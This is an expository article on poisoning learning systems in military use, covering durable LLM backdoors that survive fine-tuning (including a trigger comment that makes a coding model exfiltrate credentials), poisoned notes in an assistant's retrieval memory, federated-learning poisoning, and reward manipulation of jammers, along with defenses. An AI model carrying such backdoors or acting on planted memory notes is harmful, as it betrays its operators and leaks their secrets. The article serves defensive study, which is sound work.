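Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, searched for triggers with this property in small language models. Their triggers raised the similarity of the gradients from 0.20 to 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, applied a related idea to models that write and run software. They kept the trigger fixed and adjusted the model's parameters before handing the model to an unsuspecting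 developer. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that still produced the attacker's result after a round of clean training.

| Study and model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor built to last |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 0.5 billion | 70% | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues, 1 billion | 4% | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion | 8% | 21% |
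| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | 20% | 74% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | 7% | 37% |

Zhan's team then trained the models further by rewarding them for solving programming tasks, and the percentages moved by no more than two points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the final success rate on real programming problems was the same with the ordinary backdoor as with the durable one, and neither backdoor fired in any of 100 tests without the trigger. The 30-billion-parameter model was easier to suspect because its success rate fell from 33.7% before the backdoor went in to only about 5% after all the training, with either backdoor.

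Methods that preserve a model's old skills can also preserve its backdoors. When Cui and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on new tasks without revisiting the old one, the durable backdoor's success rate dropped to 67%. When they replayed clean examples of the old task to maintain the model's skill, the rate went back to 100%. Li and colleagues call this the "persistence paradox." Guo's team exploited it by placing a backdoor in the parameters that matter most to the first task and therefore change least afterward. In most of their tests, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time at the end of training.

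To plant any of the durable backdoors, an attacker must either supply the model, as in Cui's and Zhan's work, or control the training of at least one task or the training code, as in Guo's and Li's. An enemy that only flies drones past a sensor has no such access, and the evidence suggests that any backdoor it managed to plant would fade within a few tasks unless it kept renewing it. The durable backdoors matter more for an army that builds on a downloaded model or borrowed code and relies on its own later training to remove any backdoor.

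### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data has been the defender's main reassurance so far, because it limits how far a steady stream of false observations can move an average and weakens most backdoors. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data had the opposite effect.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, still answered everyone in English. But when the researchers mixed the same lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps as the mixed set did not have this effect.

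Number lists can carry a language only if both models start as copies of each other. A second experiment, on a small digit classifier, needed no such connection. The poison consisted of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. After training, the patch made the classifier read other digits, which the attacker had never touched, as 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean pictures of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the amount of clean data was not the cause. The clean pictures of 0 to 4 spread the backdoor to other digits but made little difference on 0 to 4, where the patch worked almost every time with or without them.

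The air-defense sensor shows why this could happen. From the enemy's harmless flights alone, the classifier could learn to associate harmlessness either with the odd flicker in their echo or with being a small, slow drone. Then the defender adds a library of similar drones without the flicker, all correctly labeled hostile. Now only the flicker separates the two groups, so the defender's own accurate data leads the classifier to rely on the flicker.

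Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The number $q$ says how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical apart from the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the original model resists changing its response to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives:

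| Clean examples | Strength if they match closely ($q = 1$) | Strength if they match loosely ($q = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% |

Unrelated clean data ($q = 0$) leaves the strength at 3%, regardless of the amount. This matches the experiments, where the German disappeared when the team replaced the clean number lists with general questions and answers. It also disappeared in all nine settings where the team removed the names from the prompts. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones for the effect to appear.

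The result applies to models complex enough to hold a backdoor, and the language models in these tests were small. It leaves the earlier formulas for an average intact, because an average stores one number and has nothing to attach a trigger to. The result is still a problem for anyone who inspects field data one batch at a time. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were. An engineer who trained a trial model on only a suspicious batch could find nothing wrong, approve the batch, and create the backdoor by adding the batch to the main collection.

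Retraining between missions mixes any poisoned examples with clean ones in the same training set, as Clarke's team did. Their results don't show what happens when clean data arrives in later updates, as it would during a mission. The work on fading backdoors is more relevant to that case.

### From one unit to the fleet

Armed forces have good reasons to let machines share what they learn, since a drone that meets a new jammer on Monday could prepare the rest by Tuesday. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that real-time battlefield learning for drones is getting more attention as militaries try to keep up with new threats. Tomsett, Chan and Chakraborty (2019), researchers from IBM and the US Army Research Laboratory, had already studied model poisoning in military coalitions, whose units have to learn together over poor communications with an enemy present, in *Model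 poisoning attacks against distributed machine learning systems*.

Federated learning spreads the lessons while the raw recordings stay on each unit. In its simplest version, the server averages the changes $u_n$ that $N$ units send in, adds the result to the shared model $w_t$ and sends everyone the new version:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u_n$$

A captured unit can send any numbers it likes. Suppose 49 of 50 sensors each report a change of +0.1 and the enemy controls the last one. It wants the average to come out at −1, so it reports −54.9, which cancels the others and supplies the rest. Pang's attacker used the same arithmetic to make up for the updates it couldn't alter. The method requires a good idea of what the honest units will send, and a report 549 times the normal size is hard to miss. If the server limits every report to 0.1 in either direction, the captured sensor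 can only pull the average from 0.1 down to 0.096. (Servers can also combine updates in ways that resist outliers.)

A deceived unit is different because its report is honest. In the earlier example, six unarmed drones lowered the classifier's weight from 2 to −0.14 and made the sensor classify the next drone as harmless. If one sensor in 50 sees six such drones and the others see nothing relevant, the shared weight drops only to 1.96. The enemy would need more than 60 such rounds to make the whole fleet classify these drones as harmless, and a few clean examples from other sensors would undo much of the change.

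But the enemy can target more than one sensor. If it sends six drones past each of 30 of the 50 sensors, the shared weight falls to 0.71 in the first round and −0.18 in the second. All 50 sensors then label the drone harmless, including the 20 that have never seen one. No report is forged or unusually large, and a server that looks for outliers would find the 20 unaffected sensors in the minority. Some servers also give more influence to units that have learned from more examples, and the enemy can increase the number of examples by flying more often.

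The share of participants an attacker can realistically control depends on the size of the system. In a consumer service with ten million phones, an attacker must control 100,000 of them to reach 1%. In a fleet of 50 sensors, a single captured one is already 2%. The share of deceived sensors could be far higher, because it depends on how many of them watch the same enemy. Reassuring results from large civilian systems therefore can't be applied to a small military fleet without recalculating the attacker's share.

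Tomsett's team looked at systems with no central server, which suit a battlefield where links fail. Units in such a system can average their models with those of their neighbors, and a false lesson then spreads from one unit to the next. For example, three sensors might be arranged in a row, each exchanging values only with those next to it. An adversary has captured the first, which always reports −1. The other two start at +1, and in every round each replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbors'.

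| Round | Captured sensor | Middle sensor | Far sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.07 | 0.39 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.36 | −0.04 |

After five rounds, the far sensor's value has turned negative, even though it never exchanged a message with the captured sensor. If the exchanges continue, both honest sensors approach −1 because the captured one never adjusts its value to theirs. A longer row would only delay this. Fresh clean data at the honest sensors would limit the shift, so the danger is greatest when they share often and observe little.

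### False records in an assistant's memory

Military staffs also use assistants built on language models, and many such assistants keep a long-term memory. The assistant saves notes on past conversations, documents and tasks. When a new question arrives, it looks up the few notes most similar to the question and reads them before answering. By the definition used here, an assistant that adds unreviewed notes during an operation is learning in-mission, even if its parameters never change.

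An enemy can mislead an assistant about one subject by writing a very small share of its memory. Suppose an assistant holds 10,000 notes and reads the five closest to each question. Two genuine notes mention a certain bridge. The enemy knows that its radio traffic is overheard, so it sends three false reports that the bridge can't carry tanks, and the assistant stores them as notes. The enemy has now written 0.03% of the memory but 60% of what the assistant reads about the bridge. A drone hovering in one radar cell causes the same problem, because it supplies a tiny share of the data overall but a large share for that cell. Tests on any other subject would not reveal the false reports.

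The false notes can also multiply. If the assistant answers a planner's question about the bridge and saves its answer, the memory gains a fourth note in the assistant's own words, with no sign of its enemy origin. Deleting the three intercepted reports would not remove this note. Several assistants that share one memory would all read it, much as a fleet shares a poisoned update, but the note would not be weakened by averaging it with others.

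A note could also trigger a backdoor in the underlying model. Zhan and colleagues used a comment in program code as the trigger. After all the clean training, the 7-billion-parameter model with the durable backdoor still produced a command to send secret credentials to the attacker in 76 of 100 triggered cases. The comment was in the current task's files, not in stored memory, but the model would also read a retrieved note as text before acting. An enemy who could tamper with both the model and its memory could leave such a note there for months, until someone asked a question that retrieved it.

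## Systems that learn from success, failure and the enemy's reactions

Some learning systems receive no labels. They try different actions, measure how well each one worked and use the better ones more often, a method called reinforcement learning. *Jamming Bandits* (2014) applies this method to a radio jammer. The jammer starts with little information about the radio link it attacks, tries different signals and takes its rate of successful jamming as the reward. A patrol planner could do the same with routes, counting each uneventful trip as a success. In both cases the result depends on the enemy, which decides how its radios behave after jamming and which patrols it leaves alone.

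Designers want this kind of learning to happen during missions. *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) describes electronic warfare systems that compare a technique's expected and observed effects, then adjust their choices with little human supervision. Haigh, a consultant who has worked on such systems for decades, wants them to learn from a single observation, because a rare enemy radar mode could be lethal before they observe it again.

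### Three ways to falsify the lesson

The enemy can pretend that a weak action works. When a jammer uses its less effective technique, for example, enemy operators can fall silent or change frequency as if they had lost the link. The enemy can also hide the effect of a strong action, for example by sending meaningless traffic on the jammed channel while the real messages travel by cable. To mislead a system that plans patrols, the enemy can harass every patrol on the safe road and leave the dangerous road quiet until a convoy worth ambushing uses it.

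The third way is to change the situation in which the system learns. The enemy can use old radios that the weak technique does disrupt, let the jammer correctly learn that the technique works, and then switch to newer radios. As with the Gerbera drones that first flew unarmed, this leaves no false record to find afterwards. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs such a sequence, in which the adversary varies the attacker type and attack intensity. A defender who relies on past frequencies keeps choosing badly, and the losses grow in proportion to time.

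### A jammer with two techniques

Suppose a jammer has two techniques. Technique A disrupts the enemy's link 60% of the time and technique B 20%. The jammer stores an estimated success rate for each, and both estimates start out correct. After using a technique, it moves that technique's estimate part of the way toward the new result, here one-tenth, as the air-defense sensor does with its stored level. An apparent success counts as 100% and an apparent failure as 0%. The jammer uses the technique with the higher estimate in 95% of rounds and the other in 5%, because otherwise it would never detect a change in the other's success rate.

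Now the enemy acts as though its link had failed every time the jammer tries B:

| Apparent successes of B in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for B | 20% | 28% | 35% | 42% | 48% | 53% | 57% | 62% |

If A's estimate stays at 60% (in practice it would vary with chance), B's estimate passes it after seven attempts with B, and the jammer switches to B, which rarely works. The jammer tries B only once in 20 rounds, so this takes about 140 rounds.

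Hiding the effect of A is much faster. Eleven apparent failures in a row lower the estimate for A from 60% to 19%. The jammer uses A nearly all the time, so those failures take only about 12 rounds.

Hiding successes also takes fewer interventions to sustain than faking them. Once the jammer favors B, it uses A in only 50 of every 1,000 rounds and B in the rest. The enemy has to fake a success in at least 40% of the rounds with B, or about 380 times, to keep B's apparent success rate above 60%. It has to hide a success in at least 40% of the rounds with A, or about 20 times, to keep A's apparent rate below 20%.

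An enemy that falls silent to make failed jamming look successful gives up that channel, so it needs another way to send its messages or must have little to send. Hiding the effect of successful jamming also requires a spare channel. Both deceptions depend on the jammer having no independent way to check its effect.

Learning from a single observation would make the deception far easier. If the jammer replaced its old estimate entirely with each new result, one faked success would raise its estimate for B to 100%. Haigh proposes combining learning with physical knowledge to compensate for scarce data, which could stop a jammer from accepting a physically impossible result. This would help less where B could plausibly have worked.

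### How little manipulation is enough

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much an attacker has to alter the rewards to control a learner of this type. A bandit algorithm chooses one of $K$ actions in each round and receives a reward. Each action has a fixed average reward, which neither the learner nor the attacker knows. The attacker sees the chosen action and the true reward, then subtracts an amount $\alpha_t$ from the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose one inferior action, the target, almost every time.

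One of the algorithms they attacked, called ε-greedy, uses the action with the best record except in a small share of rounds, when it explores by choosing at random. If that share shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, the attacker can succeed with a total alteration of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\alpha_t| = \widehat{O}\left(\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much better action $i$ is than the target on average, or zero if it is no better, and $\sigma$ measures the random variation in rewards. The symbol $\widehat{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors and some terms that grow even more slowly. The logarithm matters most, because $\log T$ only doubles when the number of rounds $T$ rises from 10,000 to 100 million.

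The total stays small for the same reason that hiding A takes less interference than promoting B. The attacker lowers the rewards of the better actions, so the learner stops choosing them. The attacker then has to interfere only when the learner tries them again while exploring. Raising the reward of the target action instead would require interference in almost every round.

In a simulation with two actions, the learner chose the inferior one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. Because its exploration rate fell as $1/t$, the learner explored only about ten times, and about half of those random choices were the better action. Jun's team also attacked UCB, an algorithm that favors actions it has seldom tried. Over 10 million rounds, UCB chose the inferior action in all but two rounds under attack and in 156 without it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*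 (2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proved that no attack can do much better.

These results assume that the attacker sees every action and every true reward and can lower a reward by any amount, which is more than an enemy in the field is likely to manage. If a jammer records only success or failure, the enemy can't make a result look worse than a failure, and Jun and colleagues say that limited or yes-or-no rewards need a new analysis. The amount of tampering needed also grows logarithmically only if the system explores less and less over time. A system that has to follow a changing enemy must keep exploring, so the tampering needed grows in proportion to time, although the enemy may have to hide as few as 20 successes per 1,000 rounds.

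Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, considered an attacker who changes the action itself, so that the learner credits the result to the wrong action. This again requires an amount of manipulation that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, $T$, but the attacker would need access to something between the jammer's software and its antenna. They also designed an algorithm whose loss is at most of the order of $\max\{\log T, A\}$, where $A$ is an upper limit, known to the designer in advance, on the total manipulation. If the enemy can interfere in a steady share of rounds, $A$ grows as fast as $T$ and the bound guarantees little.

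### A defender who studies the wrong opponent

A patrol planner can also learn what the enemy values from the enemy's choices. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an enemy can exploit this. In the paper's example, the defender has one guard and two targets, which could be a depot and a bridge. The table gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

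| | Attack the depot | Attack the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the depot | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard the bridge | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The attacker can find out how often the defender guards each place, but not where the guard will be on a given night. A defender who knows these payoffs guards the depot 75% of the time and the bridge 25%, so either attack earns the attacker 0.75 on average. If the defender guards the depot very slightly less, the attacker does better by attacking it, and the defender loses only about 0.25 on average.

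A defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try different patrol schedules and see which target the attacker chooses under each. An attacker that values the depot at 3 can respond to each schedule as if the depot were worth only 1. The defender then concludes that the two targets are equally attractive to the attacker and guards each half the time. When the attacker then attacks the depot, its average gain is 1.5 instead of 0.75, and the defender's loss doubles to 0.5. As long as the attacker keeps responding this way, the defender can't distinguish it from one that really values the depot at 1.

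Gan and colleagues proved that in games of this type an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the defender's maximin strategy, the one that makes the defender's worst possible outcome as good as possible. The defender could have worked out that strategy without learning anything about the attacker, so in this model the deception removes the benefit of learning but leaves the defender no worse off than if it had never learned. The jammer lacks this protection, since it would have done better by sticking with A.

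Their countermeasure is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy for using what it learns. For example, it can guard the second target one percentage point less than it otherwise would, so after learning "half and half," it guards the depot 50% of the time and the bridge 49%. An attacker that has pretended to value both equally must then attack the bridge to keep up the pretence, which earns it 0.51. It would have earned 0.75 by being honest, so it no longer gains from this particular lie.

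The team found a fast method for computing the best such policy given a list of possible attacker types. In randomly generated games, a defender who ignored the deception usually lost little. The loss was much larger when the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other type then had an incentive to imitate that attacker. In those games, the best policy recovered most of the loss, and sometimes nearly all of it.

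The countermeasure works only if the attacker keeps up the pretense, and Gan and colleagues do not account for an attacker who stops. In the example, an attacker who drops the pretense and strikes the depot still earns 1.5 on average. Doing so reveals the deception, but that matters much less to an army preparing one decisive raid than to a poacher who plans to come back every week.

### What a low regret does and doesn't guarantee

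Many online algorithms come with a guarantee about regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same enemy moves:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, e_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, e_t)$$

In this formula, $a_t$ is the learner's action, $e_t$ the enemy's, and $u$ the learner's payoff. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks toward zero.

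A learner can have no regret and still lose badly when it matters. Suppose a planner guards whichever of two roads the enemy has attacked more often, starting with the north road. The enemy attacks the north road for 100 nights and fails every time. It then attacks the south road for 100 nights and succeeds every time, because the north road has still been attacked more often. The planner guarded the right road on 100 of the 200 nights. Guarding the same road every night, whether north or south, would also have been right on 100, so the regret is zero.

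Over the whole period, the enemy succeeded on half the nights, no more than if it had picked a road at random. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved a general version of this limit in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019). When the learner has only two actions, a strategic opponent can't average more than its Stackelberg value, which is what it would get by announcing its best strategy in advance and letting the learner respond. With more than two actions, the opponent can get more from some learners that favor whichever action has worked best on average so far. But an average doesn't show when the successes come, and an enemy planning an offensive would accept 100 failed feints if they led to 100 unopposed raids.

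Deng and colleagues also found that the limit holds for any number of actions if the learner keeps its "swap regret" low, meaning that it could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) adds that finding the most profitable way to play against a no-regret learner can be computationally hard. In small games, however, a plan as simple as switching roads does well enough.

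Radar researchers have tried learning algorithms built for hostile conditions, such as EXP3, which randomizes its choices and doesn't assume that each action has a fixed average reward. In *Constrained Online Learning to Mitigate Distortion Effects in Pulse-Agile Cognitive Radar* (2020), a simulated jammer moved into whichever band the radar had just used. EXP3 did better against it than Thompson sampling, which assumes fixed averages. But EXP3 learned more slowly under ordinary interference from mobile phone networks, so using it has a drawback when nobody is attacking the radar.

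Even EXP3's usual guarantee assumes the enemy fixed the rewards in advance. In *Adversarial Multi-Player Bandits for Cognitive Radar Networks* (2021), an emitter copied the previous choice of one radar in a network. The algorithms designed for adversaries did best, but the network still performed poorly.

### From a warning in 2008 to learning jammers

Clancy and Goergen (2008), in *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, warned early on that a radio able to learn from its environment "can also be taught by its environment." A cognitive radio tries different settings and keeps those that give the best overall score for power use, data rate and security. Suppose an attacker wants it to avoid its stronger encryption. The attacker jams the channel whenever the radio tries that setting, and leaves the weaker one alone. The radio will learn to prefer weak encryption if the jammed data rate $r_1$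 satisfies

$$r_1 < r_2 - \frac{w_3}{w_2}\,(s_2 - s_1)$$

where $r_2$ is the normal rate, $s_2$ and $s_1$ are the higher and lower security levels, and $w_3$ and $w_2$ are the weights the radio gives to security and rate. If one extra level of security is worth 4 megabits per second to the radio and the normal rate is 10, slowing the link to just under 6 is enough. The attacker doesn't have to break the encryption or even block the link.

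Clancy and Goergen compared this to an engineer who finds that a link fails whenever encryption is on, and eventually turns the encryption off. They also described how a radio could learn to transmit only when a licensed user is active, and so become a jammer itself. Another of their ideas was a learned behavior that makes neighboring radios learn it too, spreading like a virus. They based these arguments on the logic of the algorithms and did not run an experiment. They noted that such attacks on a radio's settings work only while it is learning online.

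Ten years later, the US Army-funded study *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) applied the attack to a learning jammer. In a simulation, the jammer listened for the short acknowledgments that a receiver sends after each successful message and trained a neural network to predict the next one. This reduced the transmitter's throughput from 0.766 packets per time slot to 0.050, while random jamming reduced it only to 0.383.

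The transmitter then made a few deliberate mistakes, such as staying silent on a free channel. It made them when its own classifier's confidence was highest, because those mistakes misled the jammer most. The transmitter's output rose to 0.216, which recovered about 23% of what it had lost to jamming. The deliberate mistakes had no effect on jammers that didn't learn.

Other research has looked at how a radar can mislead an enemy who studies it. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) simulated a radar that deliberately responded slightly worse than it could have. This reduced the radar's performance a little but made the enemy much worse at working out its strategy.

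Recent simulations show that learning can be useful against a jammer and that well-timed false feedback can spoil it. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a radio trained against a jammer that ignores its behavior will fail against one that adapts. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, extend their earlier work on a frequency-hopping radar with two algorithms. One keeps regret near the order of $\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ rounds, whatever the jammer's strategy. The other learns how the jammer reacts to recent moves and can improve faster, but only has this advantage if the jammer keeps reacting in the same way.

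Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, attacked a simulated radio that learned to set its power and adjust a panel that reflects its signal. The learning algorithm made two estimates of how good each action was. The attacker lowered the reward only when these estimates differed by an unusually large amount, and then only half the time, so it altered about one reward in eight. This did more damage than altering every second reward on a fixed schedule. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes a cruder attack that reverses the reward whenever the radio is performing well.

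An enemy without access to the radio can't read its internal estimates, but the enemy could guess that they are least certain when the radio faces something new, and save its most convincing deception for the first encounters with new equipment.

### Laboratory radios and flight tests

A defender loses little by deceiving a jammer into repeatedly attacking a channel that nobody needs. Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks*, proposed sacrificing one channel to draw the jammer while the real traffic used others. By their analysis, a single user with three channels could keep more than half of the signal power that would be available without jamming.

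*Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (Hazra and Harshan, 2026) tests a related deception with real radios in a laboratory. The jammer attacks one band and measures the energy on all of them, so that it can follow if the victim changes bands. The victim moves its messages to a helper's band, and the two share their transmissions between both bands so that the energy readings hardly change. The team recorded these readings and trained several classifiers to detect the move, but the classifiers could not do so with high probability, even after training on examples of the deception.

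The experiment provides stronger evidence than a simulation would that the enemy can make real feedback look normal. But the classifiers learned from recordings before the test, so the experiment tricked a jammer into a wrong decision without changing what it had learned. A jammer that counted unchanged readings as success would presumably learn that attacking the empty band works.

Flight tests have not yet examined how a learning system would cope with an enemy's staged reactions. L3Harris (2026) reported a flight in which autonomous electronic warfare software sensed threats, shared what it found and guided other drones through a safe zone in real time. In Project Overwatch, Lockheed Martin flew an already trained model that helped a pilot identify the sources of radio signals. These company announcements show only that such software can work in the air.

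Haigh argues that testers should evaluate how a system learns, because the model they approve will change after deployment. For a jammer that learns from its own results, this would mean flying it against an opposing team allowed to fake the jammer's failures and successes, and continuing the test long enough for the deception to reverse the jammer's estimates.

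## Defenses and what each one guarantees

Every defense against poisoning relies on something the enemy can't alter, such as a set of clean examples, a person who labels correctly or a saved copy of an earlier model. A system in the field may not have that resource, and without it the guarantee no longer holds. Even when nobody is attacking, a rule that keeps out false observations usually keeps out some true ones too.

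Many of these defenses are update gates, rules that determine which observations may change the system or which changes may take effect. The simplest gate is a filter that checks each observation before the system learns from it.

### Limiting the size of an input

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) analyzes how well several filters protect a linear classifier that learns by online gradient descent. The attacker knows the model and the filter's exact rule, and can add only examples that the filter accepts to the stream.

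The most basic filter discards any observation whose measurements are too large overall. It slows the attacker but never stops it. The attacker picks an example that points from the current weights toward the weights it wants, and each such example removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. To bring the model within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a target whose weights have length $\lambda$, the attacker needs no more than about

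$$K = C \ln\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. If each one removes 10% of the remaining distance, 22 examples cover nine tenths of the way, 44 cover 99% and 66 cover 99.9%.

The constant $C$ grows as the size limit shrinks. Once the limit is tight, halving it roughly doubles the number of examples the attacker needs, but a tight limit also discards clean data. In the team's tests, tight limits held off the attacks at low learning rates, but the attacks succeeded again when the team raised the learning rate to 1.

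### Correct labels from someone the defender trusts

Wang and colleagues proved that if a trusted person or program supplies every label, but the enemy can still choose what to show the system, an attack can become impossible or remain as fast as before.

Each update to a linear classifier adds a positive multiple of $yx$, the product of label and measurements, to the model's weights. If all the products that correct labeling allows lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, no number of correctly labeled examples can move the weights toward the other side. With the single measurement from the earlier example, this condition holds when every hostile object has a positive $x$ and every harmless one a negative $x$. Each correctly labeled object then raises the weight, so the six unarmed drones can't lower it.

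But an attacking drone with $x = -1$ lowers the weight even when it is labeled correctly. If the enemy can also send examples that lower the weight by smaller amounts, it can steer the model to its target as quickly as if it had written the labels itself. Trusted labeling therefore protects a sensor only if the enemy can't build an object that shifts the model the wrong way when correctly labeled. The armed Gerbera suggests that the enemy can sometimes build such an object.

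There are also cases in between. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the attacker wants it to be 1, and the learning rate is 1. A single example with a product of about 1.63 is enough. The attacker needs at least 8 examples if the only available product is 10, and at least 551 if it is 20, because the classifier is already almost certain about these examples and learns very little from each. Wang's team did not test trusted labeling experimentally because they had no suitable labeling rule for their datasets.

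### The slab filter

A better filter compares each observation with clean examples of the class it supposedly belongs to. The defender collects these examples before the enemy can touch them and computes the average of each class, $\mu_+$ for hostile and $\mu_-$ for harmless. The slab filter then measures how far an observation lies from its class average, counting only distance along the line that joins the two averages. It accepts an observation if

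$$\left|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot(x - \mu_y)\right| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ sets the width of the accepted band. Suppose that, on a single measurement, hostile objects average 0.6 and harmless ones −0.6, and the filter accepts anything within 0.4 of the right average. An unarmed drone at $x = 1$ with the label "harmless" is 1.6 away from the harmless average, so the filter discards it. Accepted hostile objects lie between 0.2 and 1, and accepted harmless ones between −1 and −0.2. Every accepted example raises the weight, so the enemy can't reverse the classifier.

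If the band widens to 0.7, the filter accepts "harmless" objects up to $x = 0.1$. Each of these lowers the weight slightly, and about 77 of them push it from 2 to below zero, whereas six flights were enough without the filter.

Wang and colleagues compared the filters on tumor measurements, movie reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The slab filter was the strongest on all four datasets. It could still block the attacks with a band wide enough to keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples. A second filter, which measures distance from the class average in every direction, did better than the size limit on three datasets but not on the movie reviews.

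The slab filter's guarantee covers only attacks that must move the model backward along the line between the class averages, such as a complete reversal. An attack that trains the classifier to respond to another feature, such as an odd flicker in the echo, may not need to move it that way. The filter also blocks correct data that would move the model backward along that line. If a new type of harmless drone looks like the old hostile ones, the filter discards every correctly labeled example of it until someone computes new averages from data the defender trusts.

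### Why the same poison fails on one task and works on another

A filter only has to slow the attacker enough for clean data to repair the damage. Wang and colleagues show how much a filter's success depends on the task by comparing two cases with the same learner, the same size limit and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

In the easy case, each object has one measurement, 1 or −1, and its sign gives the correct label. The classifier is right whenever its weight is positive. One poisoned example can lower the weight from zero or above to −0.5 at most, and the next clean example makes it positive again. Several poisoned examples in a row can push it lower, but below zero each one lowers the weight by at most 0.5, while each clean one raises it by at least 0.5. A poisoned example therefore causes at most one error, and errors stay at or below 10% of the clean examples. (The very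 first example can add one more, because the classifier hasn't learned anything yet.)

In the hard case, there are 10,000 measurements, and each clean example has a value in only one of them, so the classifier learns about only one weight from it. The attacker gives each poisoned example small values in 1,000 measurements, which keeps the example within the size limit and lowers 1,000 weights at once.

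On average, one in every 10,000 clean examples updates a given weight, raising it by about 0.5. In the same period, 1,000 poisoned examples arrive. Together they can lower each of the 10,000 weights 100 times, by at least 0.016 each time, or about 1.6 in total, which is three times what the attacker needs to cancel the clean update. By always choosing weights that are still at zero or above, the attacker keeps most of them slightly negative. The team proved that, with a probability above 99%, such an attacker causes errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

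The experiments followed the same pattern. With 10% of the stream poisoned, the attack did the least damage on the tumor data, which has nine measurements. It did the most on the movie reviews, which have 100 less structured measurements, and under weak filters it caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. A sensor that classifies drones by speed, path and flicker is probably closer to the tumor data. One that learns from whole radar images may be closer to the movie reviews, although the proofs don't cover neural networks.

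### Certificates against an attacker who adapts

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage that any attack within stated bounds can do. Testing a system against a few known attacks can't establish such a limit, because a better attack might do more damage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives certificates for attackers who watch the model change and choose each false example accordingly. Earlier certificates applied only to attackers who poison a dataset once, before training starts.

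In their setting, each new example is false with a fixed probability $\nu$, and the attacker can choose it from a limited set. The certificate is

$$\text{average loss} \le \max_{w,\,z}\Big(\ell(w) + \mathbb{E}[V(w')] - V(w)\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the current model, $z$ is the attacker's choice and $w'$ is the model after the next update. $V$ can be any function that assigns a number to each model. For every possible model and every choice by the attacker, the formula adds the current loss to the expected change in $V$, then takes the largest result. Over a long run the rises and falls in $V$ cancel out, so the average loss can't exceed that maximum. The defender then looks for the $V$ that makes the maximum as low as possible.

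For the air-defense sensor's stored level, a suitable $V$ is a multiple of the squared error. If false returns must lie within 10 of the true average and the sensor learns slowly, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most $10\nu$. An enemy that supplies 10% of the returns can therefore shift the level by about 1, and one that supplies 75% can shift it by about 7.5. For the detector analyzed earlier, the limit at 75% was 30, because it accepted anything near its current average, which the enemy could move. Filtering around the true average makes the limit much lower, but the defender has to know that average, and the sensor can't adapt if the weather moves the level far from it.

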